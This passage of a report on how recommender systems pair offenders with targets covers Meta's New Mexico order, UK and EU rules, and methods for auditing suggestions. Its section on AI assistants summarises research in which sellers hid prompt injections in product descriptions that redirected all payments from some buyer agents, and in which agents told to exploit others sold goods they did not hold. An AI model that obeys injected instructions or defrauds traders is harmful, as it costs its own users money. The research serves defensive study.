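The effect can be larger than these percentages suggest, because the ranking still favours any children the filter misses. Take the earlier example of an offender with 20 slots, a pool of 1,000 accounts that includes 70 children, and a five-to-one preference for following children:

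| Children the filter misses | Left in the pool | Slots if shared by predicted follows | Slots if the highest scores fill every one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (no filter) | 70 | 5.5 | 20 |
| 35% | 25 | 2.4 | 20 |
| 10% | 7 | 0.7 | 7 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the highest scores fill every slot, a filter that misses 35% of the children doesn't reduce the number recommended to this offender, because the 25 who remain are still enough to fill all 20 slots. The numbers are illustrative, and real predictions are noisier. Meta also estimates ages from behaviour, so it catches some teenagers who registered as adults. But the example shows why accurate ages matter so much when the ranking is left unchanged.

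Mistaking an adult for a teenager is worse than the reverse, because the adult isn't subject to the rules for adults and may appear in teenagers' suggestions as someone their own age. For this reason, the judge called age verification "the key" to making the platforms safe for adolescents.

It is much easier to check whether a user is over 18 than whether they are over 13. People near 18 often have a driving licence, a passport or a history of purchases, which 12-year-olds usually lack. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) also restricts collecting data from children under 13, even to find out how old they are. For offender–target matching, the boundary at 18 matters more because it separates adults from minors.

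The judge adopted Meta's proposals on age, which he described as "far from ideal or sufficient". Meta must improve its age predictions and try within two years to build a model that detects children under 13. It must ask for proof of age when it predicts that a user is under 13, and mark the account for deletion if no proof arrives within 30 days. If it believes that someone is under 18 but can't estimate a precise age, it must treat them as under 18 until they prove otherwise. Some adults will temporarily lose features under that last rule, and the order lets them appeal.

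He rejected stronger checks, including a proposal that the youngest users acquire identification or go before a judge to establish their age. One reason was that the court had power over only one company, so he expected a serious barrier on Instagram and Facebook to "merely shift users to other, non-party platforms". He cited no measurement of this, but many American teenagers already use other platforms. In a 2024 Pew survey that he quotes elsewhere, 73% used YouTube daily, 57% used TikTok daily and 50% used Instagram daily.

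Studies of displacement usually follow offenders, but here the potential targets would move to another service. Whether they became safer would depend on how that service introduces people. Displacement is a strong argument against requiring documents at sign-up, which every new user notices, but a weak one against the ban on suggesting children to adults. A teenager is unlikely to leave Instagram just because strangers no longer receive those suggestions.

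### British and European rules

A regulator can avoid much of this problem by setting the same rule for every company. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, put its main rules on contact in its illegal content codes, which took effect in March 2025. Under these codes, services with a significant risk of grooming should not suggest children to other users or suggest new connections to children. They should also hide children's lists of connections and block direct messages to children from accounts they aren't connected to. Ofcom's separate children's codes, in force since July 2025, deal mainly with harmful content in feeds and with age checks.

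The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also recommend private accounts by default and preventing anyone from adding a child to a group without the child's consent. On ranking, they go further than Ofcom's contact rules by recommending that platforms rely more on what children say they want to see and less on their observed behaviour.

Ofcom's rule on suggestions covers both directions, so it closes the gap in the New Mexico order. It also gives up more of the benefit of suggestions, because it stops a service from suggesting two classmates to each other. The European approach keeps more of that benefit but is harder to check, for much the same reason the New Mexico judge gave. A company that follows Ofcom's codes counts as meeting the related legal duties, though it may choose other measures. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether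 a platform has complied with the Digital Services Act.

### Assistants that choose a website or a seller

An AI assistant that finds a bank's website or buys a second-hand bicycle also puts its user in contact with strangers. The likely offender is usually a fraudster, and the target is the user. Someone looking at ten search results may notice that one looks odd, but an assistant often gives a single answer, with nothing to compare it to. If the assistant also makes the payment, it's possible that nobody looks at the seller before the money is gone.

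In 2025, the internet security company Netcraft asked a GPT-4.1 model where to log in to accounts with 50 brands. About a third of the web domains in its answers didn't belong to the brand. Most of these were inactive, so the test measured wrong answers more than fraud. Separately, the AI search service Perplexity sent a user looking for Wells Fargo, an American bank, to a fake copy of its login page. Journalists have also described assistants giving out fraudsters' telephone numbers as customer service lines, but individual cases don't show how often this happens.

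An AI assistant can give a user the wrong web address for a bank even if it isn't optimized for engagement, because the model may invent a plausible address or trust a page that a fraudster wrote. Excluding bad matches is easier here than on a social network. A bank has few genuine addresses, so an assistant can check an address against a list of them, but a social network has no such list of genuine bicycle sellers.

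### Simulated markets of AI agents

Researchers have studied that harder case by building markets in which AI agents do the trading. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, created one with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, such as Mexican restaurants. Each customer's agent searched, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents and paid for an order. A purchase satisfied the customer only if it included everything requested, and its benefit was

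utility = value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. If a meal is worth $20 to the customer and costs $10, a good choice yields $10 and a bad one loses $10.

With realistic search, the leading models did better than a rule that bought the cheapest matching menu without checking other requirements. When the researchers gave the agents the three best-matching businesses, two of the models came close to the best possible result. But when the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

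The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, which made replying quickly 10 to 30 times as advantageous as making a good offer. A dishonest seller can reply as quickly as an honest one. Requiring agents to collect several offers before choosing would remove the advantage of speed, though Bansal and colleagues' results on long lists suggest keeping the number of offers small.

The researchers then had some businesses try to manipulate the buyers' agents. Their tactics ranged from invented awards and reviews to prompt injection, in which a seller hides instructions to the buyer's agent in an ordinary description. According to InfoQ (2025), prompt injection redirected all payments to the manipulative business when the buyer's agent ran on GPT-4o or either of two smaller models. False claims of authority and popularity also worked on the smaller models. Gemini 2.5 Flash generally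 resisted manipulation, except for the strongest injections. Newer models have since replaced these, so the results identify weaknesses to test for but not current rates.

An agent can also take the offender's role. *BazaarBench* (2026) simulates a market in which agents both buy and sell, as people do on eBay or Facebook Marketplace. It ran three markets for 30 simulated days. Each had 100 agents, all using the same model, such as GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The researchers then copied the markets and ran each copy for seven more days, giving selected agents ordinary instructions, a deadline, or orders to exploit other traders. Copies of the same market began from the same state, so differences between them should come mainly from the instructions.

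The failures included selling items the sellers never held. A buyer would call that fraud, but an agent might do it because it had lost track of its stock. The benchmark can examine the difference between fraud and error because it uses another language model to judge messages and recorded reasoning, though that judge can also make mistakes. In terms of routine activity theory, an agent that sells for someone needs a handler as well as a guardian for its customers, and the person who gives it a deadline may be a poor handler.

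### Which techniques have an equivalent

Most of the designs for social networks have a counterpart for assistants, but the evidence is thinner:

| On a social network | For an assistant or agent | Evidence for the counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Excluding children from adults' suggestions | Choosing only among verified sites and sellers | Indirect: agents bought well from short lists, but the lists selected for fit, not honesty |
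| Private accounts | Withholding the user's address and budget until needed | Not tested in either simulation |
| Limits on strangers' messages | Refusing to treat a seller's text as instructions | Tests show the danger, and that some models resist better than others |
| Mutual friends | Confirming a site or number through a second, independent source | Not tested in either simulation |
| Removing suspicious accounts | Blocking sites and sellers with confirmed fraud reports | Plausible, but misses new ones |
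| Warnings at first contact | Asking the user before the first payment to a new seller | Trials of warnings to people, not of approval requests from agents |
| A harm penalty | Counting the chance of fraud in the choice | Not tested in either simulation |

The harm penalty should be easier to justify for an assistant than for a friend-suggestion feature, because a buyer who loses money to a fraudster is the assistant's own user, whereas Instagram's suggestion of a child to an offender benefits the offender and harms the child. The formula from the simulated market can account for this if fit becomes a probability. Suppose a bicycle is worth $100 to the buyer. One seller asks $60 and has a 2% chance of not delivering it, while another asks $50 and has a 15% chance. The expected benefit is $38 from the first seller and $35 from the second, so the more expensive bicycle is the better choice.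 The assistant's developer may still have a conflict of interest if it earns a commission from sellers.

Requiring the user to approve an agent's payments restores a guardian, but only if the requests are rare enough that people read them. Users who are asked about every purchase will learn to press "yes" without reading. Limiting requests to new sellers and large sums would keep them useful, although a fraudster could still look convincing to a person who sees only the agent's summary.

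The largest gap in the evidence is that the simulations test agents that choose restaurants, contractors or sellers, but not ones that choose a babysitter, a flatmate or a date. The New Mexico judge made orders about Meta's chatbots because he thought users could reasonably be expected to misuse them. Meta must prevent the chatbots from having romantic or sexualised conversations with users under 18. That order covers what a chatbot says to a child, but not an assistant that introduces the child to somebody else.

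## How to detect offender–target matching in a running system

Anyone who wants to detect offender–target matching has to decide what to measure and how much of it to allow, and should decide both before looking at the data. New Mexico's First Judicial District Court refused the state's request for an independent monitor of child safety at Meta, finding the state's account of what the monitor would measure, and by what standard, too vague. The judge compared the monitor to one at a polluting factory who chooses both which pollutants to test for and how much of each to allow.

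### Defining the groups and logging exposures

An auditor first needs to define offender, target and harm. For grooming, the targets could be all accounts that the platform knows or estimates to belong to people under 18. The offenders could be adults with a confirmed violation against a child, who are a small but fairly reliable group, or the larger and less reliable group of adults whom a model flags as suspicious. Harm could mean anything from a block to a confirmed offence. It makes sense to track both, because blocks are common enough to analyse within days but often have nothing to do with abuse, while confirmed offences are rare and come to light late.

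A label based on contact with children would make the comparison partly circular, as may have happened in Instagram's 2019 study. An auditor can reduce this problem by, for example, assigning labels from behaviour between January and March and counting exposures between April and June. The same follow then no longer counts as both evidence of offending and a result of the matching, although suggestions from before January may still have shaped the behaviour used to assign the labels.

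The platform then has to log every time it shows one person's account to another, even if the viewer ignores it. Each record needs the date, the two accounts, the feature that showed the account and the version of the model behind it. It should also include whether the two people were already connected and how many friends they shared. The log should cover search results too, because otherwise a contact that began with a search will seem to have no origin.

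How long the platform keeps the log matters as much as what it contains. If a child reports abuse after eight months and the platform deletes its records after three, investigators can't use them to find out how the child and the adult met. Keeping everything for years would be expensive and intrusive. A reasonable compromise is to keep only the record investigators need for that long, which is the first exposure between each child and each unconnected adult.

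### Computing lift against similar users

The lift in suggestions of children to offenders depends heavily on the comparison group. In this invented example, minors make up 27% of offenders' suggestions:

| Comparison group | Minors in the group's suggestions | Offenders' lift |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 7% | 3.9 |
| Equally active adults of the same age and country | 9% | 3.0 |
| The same, but also following as many minors | 24% | 1.1 |

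The last row compares offenders with coaches and relatives who know many children. However, if the recommender introduced the offenders to most of the minors they follow, matching on those follows removes much of the effect the auditor wants to measure. The middle row keeps that effect but mixes it with contacts that offenders found for themselves. An auditor should report both rows and the number of children involved, because a lift of 1.1 could still mean that thousands of children appeared in offenders' suggestions.

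The auditor should estimate the margin of error by repeatedly resampling accounts rather than individual suggestions, because suggestions to the same person resemble one another. As a result, 200 offenders with 1,000 suggestions each provide far less information than 200,000 independent observations.

An analyst can use the same log to calculate the lift in the other direction, by comparing how often offenders appear in children's suggestions with how often similar adults do. The analyst can also measure how often offenders appear in each other's suggestions.

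### How label errors hide a real effect

Offenders are rare, so even a good detector mostly flags other people. Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 adult accounts, of which 1,000 belong to offenders. A detector catches 80% of the offenders and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

- Offenders flagged: 80% of 1,000 = 800
- Others flagged: 1% of 999,000 = 9,990
- Offenders' share of flagged accounts: 800 / 10,790 ≈ 7.4%

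Now suppose minors make up 27% of the suggestions that offenders receive and 7% of those that everyone else receives. If every account gets the same number of suggestions, the flagged group's share is:

7.4% × 27% + 92.6% × 7% ≈ 8.5%

The true lift is 3.9, but the flagged group's lift is about 1.2. An auditor could easily dismiss a lift that small, even though the log and the arithmetic are correct.

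An auditor who knows what share of flagged accounts belong to offenders can estimate the offenders' own rate. The flagged group is about 1.48 percentage points above the 7% baseline, and offenders make up 7.4% of the group. If the other flagged accounts are at the baseline, offenders must be about 1.48 / 0.074 = 20 points above it, or 27%.

This correction assumes that wrongly flagged adults are shown as few minors as everyone else. They may be shown more, because a detector based on contact with children will also flag football coaches. If minors make up 15% of the suggestions to wrongly flagged adults, the share for the whole flagged group is 15.9%, and the correction puts the offenders' share at about 127%. An auditor can tell from this impossible result that the assumption is wrong, but would not notice a smaller error of the same kind that produced a believable number.

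With a label as weak as the one in this example, and other adults at 7%, the flagged group could not exceed 14% even if offenders saw nothing but minors. Instagram's 2019 figure was 27%, so its label must have been much more accurate, or the people it wrongly labelled must also have seen unusually many minors.

A stricter detector is better for measurement. One that catches only 30% of offenders but wrongly flags 0.01% of other adults would flag about 400 accounts, three-quarters of which would belong to offenders. Minors would make up about 22% of the suggestions shown to this group. However, the offenders it catches may be the least careful ones. A platform can use a strict detector to measure the problem and a broader one to decide whose suggestions to restrict.

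### What a weak flag justifies

Banning all 10,790 flagged accounts would remove 800 offenders and 9,990 other people, or about 12.5 innocent users for each offender. Withholding suggestions of children from the same accounts would affect just as many innocent people, but most would never notice. A measure is worth taking if

p × harm prevented per offender > (1 − p) × cost per innocent user

where p is the share of flagged accounts that belong to offenders. At 7.4%, the harm prevented has to be at least 12.5 times the cost. Withholding a suggestion passes easily.

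When deciding whether to ban an account, the platform should count only the harm that a ban would prevent beyond what milder measures already prevent. The abuse of a child is far worse than the loss of 12 accounts, but once the platform has stopped suggesting children to the account and blocked its messages to them, a ban adds less protection, and a moderator can investigate before the platform imposes one. Mistaken bans also harm innocent users. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, counts unjustified account suspensions among the problems that Meta's latest commitments to the European Union leave unsolved.

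Meta keeps teenagers and adults it considers suspicious out of each other's suggestions. According to Meta (2023), a recent block or report by a teenager may be enough to trigger this restriction. A block is poor evidence of grooming, but it is enough to justify a restriction this mild.

The Pigg Party trial had the same problem with users who seemed risky but hadn't broken a rule. Takano and colleagues explain that a platform can do little to such users and that unclear bans are bad for users and society, so the service sent warnings instead. Even for a warning, they counted only relationships with a predicted risk above 0.95, which they put at the 99.9th percentile.

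### Tracing harm to the first recommendation

Lift measures what offenders see. To find out how harmful contacts begin, an auditor has to work backward from confirmed cases and look up when the platform first showed either person to the other.

An adult's first exposure to a child's account can come from a different source than the most recent one. Suppose an adult sees the account among suggestions on Monday, then searches for it by name on Thursday and sends a message. A platform that looks only at the last step before the message will attribute the contact to search.

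Suppose an auditor traces 1,000 harmful contacts between adults and children and finds that 600 began with a suggestion, 200 with a search and 200 with no recorded exposure. If suggestions also began 40% of harmless new contacts between adults and children, the lift for harmful ones is 1.5 (60% divided by 40%). Some or all of the 200 contacts without a record may also have begun with a suggestion, so the true share of harmful contacts that did is between 60% and 80%.

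Examining each offender–child pair separately can miss a chain of contacts. An offender might meet one pupil through a suggestion and then find ten of her classmates by reading the comments on her posts. The log would show only one of the 11 contacts as coming from a suggestion, though the other ten might not have happened without it. An auditor can look for these chains by checking, for each child, whether the offender had already contacted one of the child's friends and how that earlier contact began.

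Many cases will never appear in the platform's own reports, especially if the conversation moved to another app. Police may know about them but not how the people first met. The New Mexico court ordered Meta to keep a named contact for the state's internet crimes unit. Investigators could ask that contact for the first exposure in each case, and a yearly count of the answers would be more informative than most of what platforms now publish.

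### Withholding suggestions at random

Tracing can't show whether a contact would have happened anyway, so the platform also needs to withhold suggestions from a random group of users and count all harmful contacts. Such contacts are rare, so the experiment must be large. An 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction at the usual significance level would require about 350 harmful contacts in the group with normal suggestions and an expected 280 in the other. If one adult in 10,000 has a confirmed harmful contact with a child each month, each group needs about 3.5 million adults for a month. Facebook could easily run an experiment this large, but a small dating app could not. Counting blocks by children as well would give a faster but less specific result.

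The New Mexico order may allow a cruder experiment. Once Meta stops suggesting children to unconnected adults there, researchers could compare the state with its neighbours, as long as Meta's rules elsewhere stay the same. But the order also limits messages and strengthens warnings, so the comparison would measure the combined effect of these changes. Only one state would have the new rules, so anything else that changed there at the same time could distort the result.

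### Spillovers and whole clusters

A randomised experiment usually assumes that what happens to one person doesn't affect the others, but on a social network it often does. Suppose a platform stops suggesting half of all children to unconnected adults, and that each half would otherwise have received 100 harmful approaches. Approaches to the protected children fall by 60, to 40, but offenders redirect 30 of those 60 approaches to the other children, who now receive 130. Comparing 40 with 130 gives a reduction of 69%. The true reduction is 60% for the protected children and only 15% across the whole platform, from 200 to 170.

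Spillovers can also hide an effect. If an adult with normal suggestions befriends a child, that child may become a friend of a friend to an adult whose suggestions are withheld. The second adult can then find the child by another route. This makes the two groups more alike, so the feature looks less harmful than it is.

The Pigg Party trial may have had this problem, because it assigned users individually to the warning or control group. If a woman who received the warning left a chat room, the person harassing her could have turned to someone in the control group, which would make the warning look more effective than it was. If she passed the advice on to friends in the control group, the warning would look less effective than it was.

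*Graph Cluster Randomization* (Ugander, Karrer and colleagues, 2013) proposed assigning whole clusters of closely connected users to the same condition. Suppose an auditor wants to know what happens when the platform withholds suggestions from a child and all ten of the child's contacts. If a coin toss decides each person's condition, the chance that all 11 are in the withheld group is 1 in 2,048, so almost nobody is in the situation the auditor wants to study. If the 11 people belong to two clusters and a coin toss decides each cluster's condition, the chance is 1 in 4. Ugander and colleagues showed that the variance of the estimate can grow exponentially with the number of connections under individual assignment, and that well-chosen clusters can avoid this.

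The method works best when people have many ties within their cluster and few outside it. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) reports that Meta forms clusters by running community-detection software on its social graph. LinkedIn has developed its own version, and a later revision increased the usable sample fivefold without making the clusters worse.

Friendship clusters are less suitable here than in experiments on things that spread between friends, such as a new way to share photographs. Embedding-based suggestions can link people who have no friends in common, and an offender may approach children in many different towns, so the exposures of most concern are the ones most likely to cross a cluster's boundary. A platform could instead build the clusters from its log of who appeared in whose suggestions, and report what share of adult–child suggestions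 still crossed between clusters. If half of them did, the clustering would have done little to limit the spillover.

Clusters also reduce statistical precision. One active offender can account for many harmful contacts in the same cluster, so a thousand users in one cluster provide less information than a thousand spread across the network. The experiment therefore has to run longer or include more people, which is worthwhile for a platform with hundreds of millions of users.

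### Harms that nobody defined in advance

Everything so far assumes the auditor knows what to look for. New kinds of harm will first appear as unusual patterns, and a platform can search for these without deciding beforehand what they mean.

One possible sign of offender–target matching is a single account contacting many people who don't know one another. A teacher and an offender may each contact 30 children, but the teacher's pupils mostly know each other. If 300 of the 435 possible pairs among those children are friends on the app, the children probably share a class or a club. If only five pairs are friends, the adult has somehow selected children from different places. This measure would miss an offender who targets a single school, so it should not be the only one used.

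Blocks and reports can also cluster around an account. Suppose an ordinary adult who messages ten children has a 2% chance of being blocked by each. The chance of three or more blocks is then about 0.09%, so among a million such adults, about 860 would be blocked that often by chance. A cluster of blocks therefore doesn't prove wrongdoing, but it is a good reason to look more closely at an account, and clusters around several similar accounts are a stronger reason.

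Machine learning can combine many such signals. The model behind the Pigg Party trial used graph attention networks, which describe each user partly by their contacts and learn how much weight to give each one. Takano and colleagues trained a separate network on each of five types of interaction: private messages, avatar chats, comments, follows and likes. A second model combined the results to predict who would commit a grooming-related violation the next day. It scored a random future violator higher than a random other user 87% of the time.

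This ranking is useful, but it doesn't remove the base-rate problem, since a rare group can score higher on average and still be a small minority of those at the top. The model also learned from violations that moderators had found. Takano and colleagues assume that undetected offenders behave similarly, because avoiding explicit language is easier than hiding whom they contact. This is plausible for offenders who do much the same things, but more discreetly. For a new kind of offence, there may be no examples to learn from, so the simpler searches for unusual patterns are still needed.

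Model updates need a separate check. Platforms often release a new version to a random group of users first, so an auditor can compare that group with users who still have the old version. Besides clicks and follows, the comparison can include blocks by children, first messages from unconnected adults and reports of fraud. If the platform tests 200 such measures at the usual 5% level, about ten will look significant by chance, so it should repeat any alarming result on new users before drawing a conclusion. It should not wait for certainty before pausing an update, because a short pause does little harm.

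### What enforcement reports count

The figures companies publish about harmful conduct mostly count what the companies detected. Nathaniel Lubin made this criticism of Meta's enforcement reports in New Mexico, and the company's reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children illustrate it. In the second quarter of 2023, Facebook and Instagram sent more than 3.7 million reports, of which 3.6 million concerned shared images and videos of abuse and 48,000, or about 1.3%, involved inappropriate interactions with children. Software can match a known image, while grooming may look like an ordinary conversation until late, so the 1.3% is not evidence that grooming is rare compared with image sharing.

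The number of abuse images a platform finds can rise while its detection rate falls. Suppose users post 10,000 new abuse images in one year and the platform finds 6,000 of them. The next year they post 20,000, and it finds 11,000. The count rises by 83%, but the detection rate falls from 60% to 55%.

The New Mexico court ordered Meta to improve its rate of detecting new abuse material by at least 5% over five years. To calculate a true rate, Meta would need to estimate how much material it missed, for instance by having people review a random sample of posts. The order doesn't specify how to make that estimate. Without one, Meta could appear to comply because users had posted more abuse material.

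Changes to the reporting form can be just as misleading. Under commitments that became binding in November 2026, Facebook and Instagram users in the EU will reach the tool for reporting illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). Meta has four months to make the change. Reports will probably rise in 2027 even if harm doesn't, and an auditor who doesn't know about the new form could blame the increase on a model update. Block counts would be a useful check, since the new form shouldn't affect them much.

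### What insiders, regulators and researchers can see

Only the platform's own staff can carry out the whole procedure, because they have the exposure log, the blocks and reports, the estimates of users' ages, and the ability to switch a feature off. But their company may lose money if they find a problem, which gives them a reason to overlook it. Outsiders have less reason to do so, but they have access to far less data.

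The EU's Digital Services Act gives regulators several ways to close this gap for platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population uses each month. The European Commission can demand information and open investigations (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit were added to this group in August 2026, so the strictest rules now also cover an AI assistant and a gaming service popular with children. Article 40 requires these companies to give regulators the data needed to supervise them (Van Bael & Bellis, *European Commission Adopts Rules on Researcher Data Access under the DSA*, 2025).

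The companies must also publish yearly risk assessments and reports by outside auditors. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call these documents long, legalistic and often hard to understand, and their outlet built a tool to search them. A single table of lift by feature, calculated the same way each year, would be more informative about offender–target matching than many pages of description. A regulator has the power to ask for such a table, but first has to know that it could exist.

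Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to request platform data. *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator that handles most of the large platforms, explains that researchers can apply directly to a company for publicly accessible data, such as public posts. For restricted data, a national regulator has to vet the researchers and then send the company a reasoned request on their behalf.

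Public data is of limited use here because a post doesn't show which users the platform recommended its author to. It also may not represent what users see. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) concludes from earlier research that the data companies supply through research APIs differs from what ordinary users see.

The restricted route could provide exposure logs, but it has been slow. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes an application for TikTok data that researchers filed on the day the official portal opened in October 2025. About 80 working days later, they learned that they had failed on five of seven points, including proof of their status and of their independence from commercial interests. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that by May 2026, researchers had filed almost 50 requests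 and none had obtained data. In *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Bruns (2026) reports that the researcher Katrin Weller told a Hamburg conference in September that regulators still hadn't approved any requests.

Strict vetting is sensible for data about children and suspected offenders. Researchers must also specify data they have never seen, which is a harder problem. *Puppets or partners?* (2026), which concerns coordinated propaganda, argues that requests therefore tend to be too narrow to include data about the behaviour of whole networks. It proposes a guaranteed minimum that would include such data. Detecting offender–target matching requires the same kind of data, because studying accounts one at a time cannot reveal it.

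| Who | What they can see | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Platform staff | Exposure logs, blocks, reports and experiments | Unreported harm, and what happens on other services |
| Regulators in the EU | Risk assessments, audits and whatever data they demand | They have to know what to ask for |
| Vetted researchers in the EU | Restricted data, once a regulator approves the request | No approvals by September 2026 |
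| Other researchers | Public posts, test accounts and user surveys | Who appeared in whose suggestions |

Researchers may not need the raw logs, because a platform could run their calculation itself and return only totals, such as the number of minors it suggested to flagged and unflagged adults through each feature. The regulator could check the code and a sample of the records. Bruns reports that researchers have also asked for the results of platforms' internal experiments. These would be particularly valuable because they could show what a feature caused without revealing anything about any individual child.

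The New Mexico court ordered Meta to maintain its existing research tools and had university oversight boards, instead of the company, decide which researchers and projects qualify for access. This prevents Meta from turning away its critics, but the order doesn't add exposure logs to the data the tools provide.

### Privacy, unreported harm and adaptation

A log of which adults saw which children would be dangerous if misused. The platform should limit who can query it, release only totals to most analysts, and withhold any total small enough to identify someone. Privacy rules can also make detection less precise. Japan's constitution protects the secrecy of communications, which severely restricted Takano and colleagues' use of message text. That is partly why they couldn't tell offenders from targets.

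Comparing two detection methods can give a rough estimate of how much harm goes unreported. Suppose that in one month software finds 400 cases of grooming, children report 100, and 20 cases appear on both lists. The software found 20% of the cases children reported. If it also finds 20% of the cases they don't report, there were about 2,000 cases in total, although the two lists together contain only 480. The real number is probably higher, because a case a child keeps secret may also be harder for software to recognise.

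Offenders who learn which behaviour leads to restrictions may start to behave more like other users. A fall in flagged accounts could then mean either that there are fewer offenders or that the detector no longer detects them. The platform can check by counting how many of the offenders whom the police identified independently it had already flagged. If the detector was supposed to catch 80% but had flagged only 20 of the last 50, its real rate is closer to 40%, and every calculation that used 80% needs correcting. Adaptation can still reduce harm, because an offender who avoids attention by approaching five children a month instead of 40 is harder to detect but approaches 35 fewer children.
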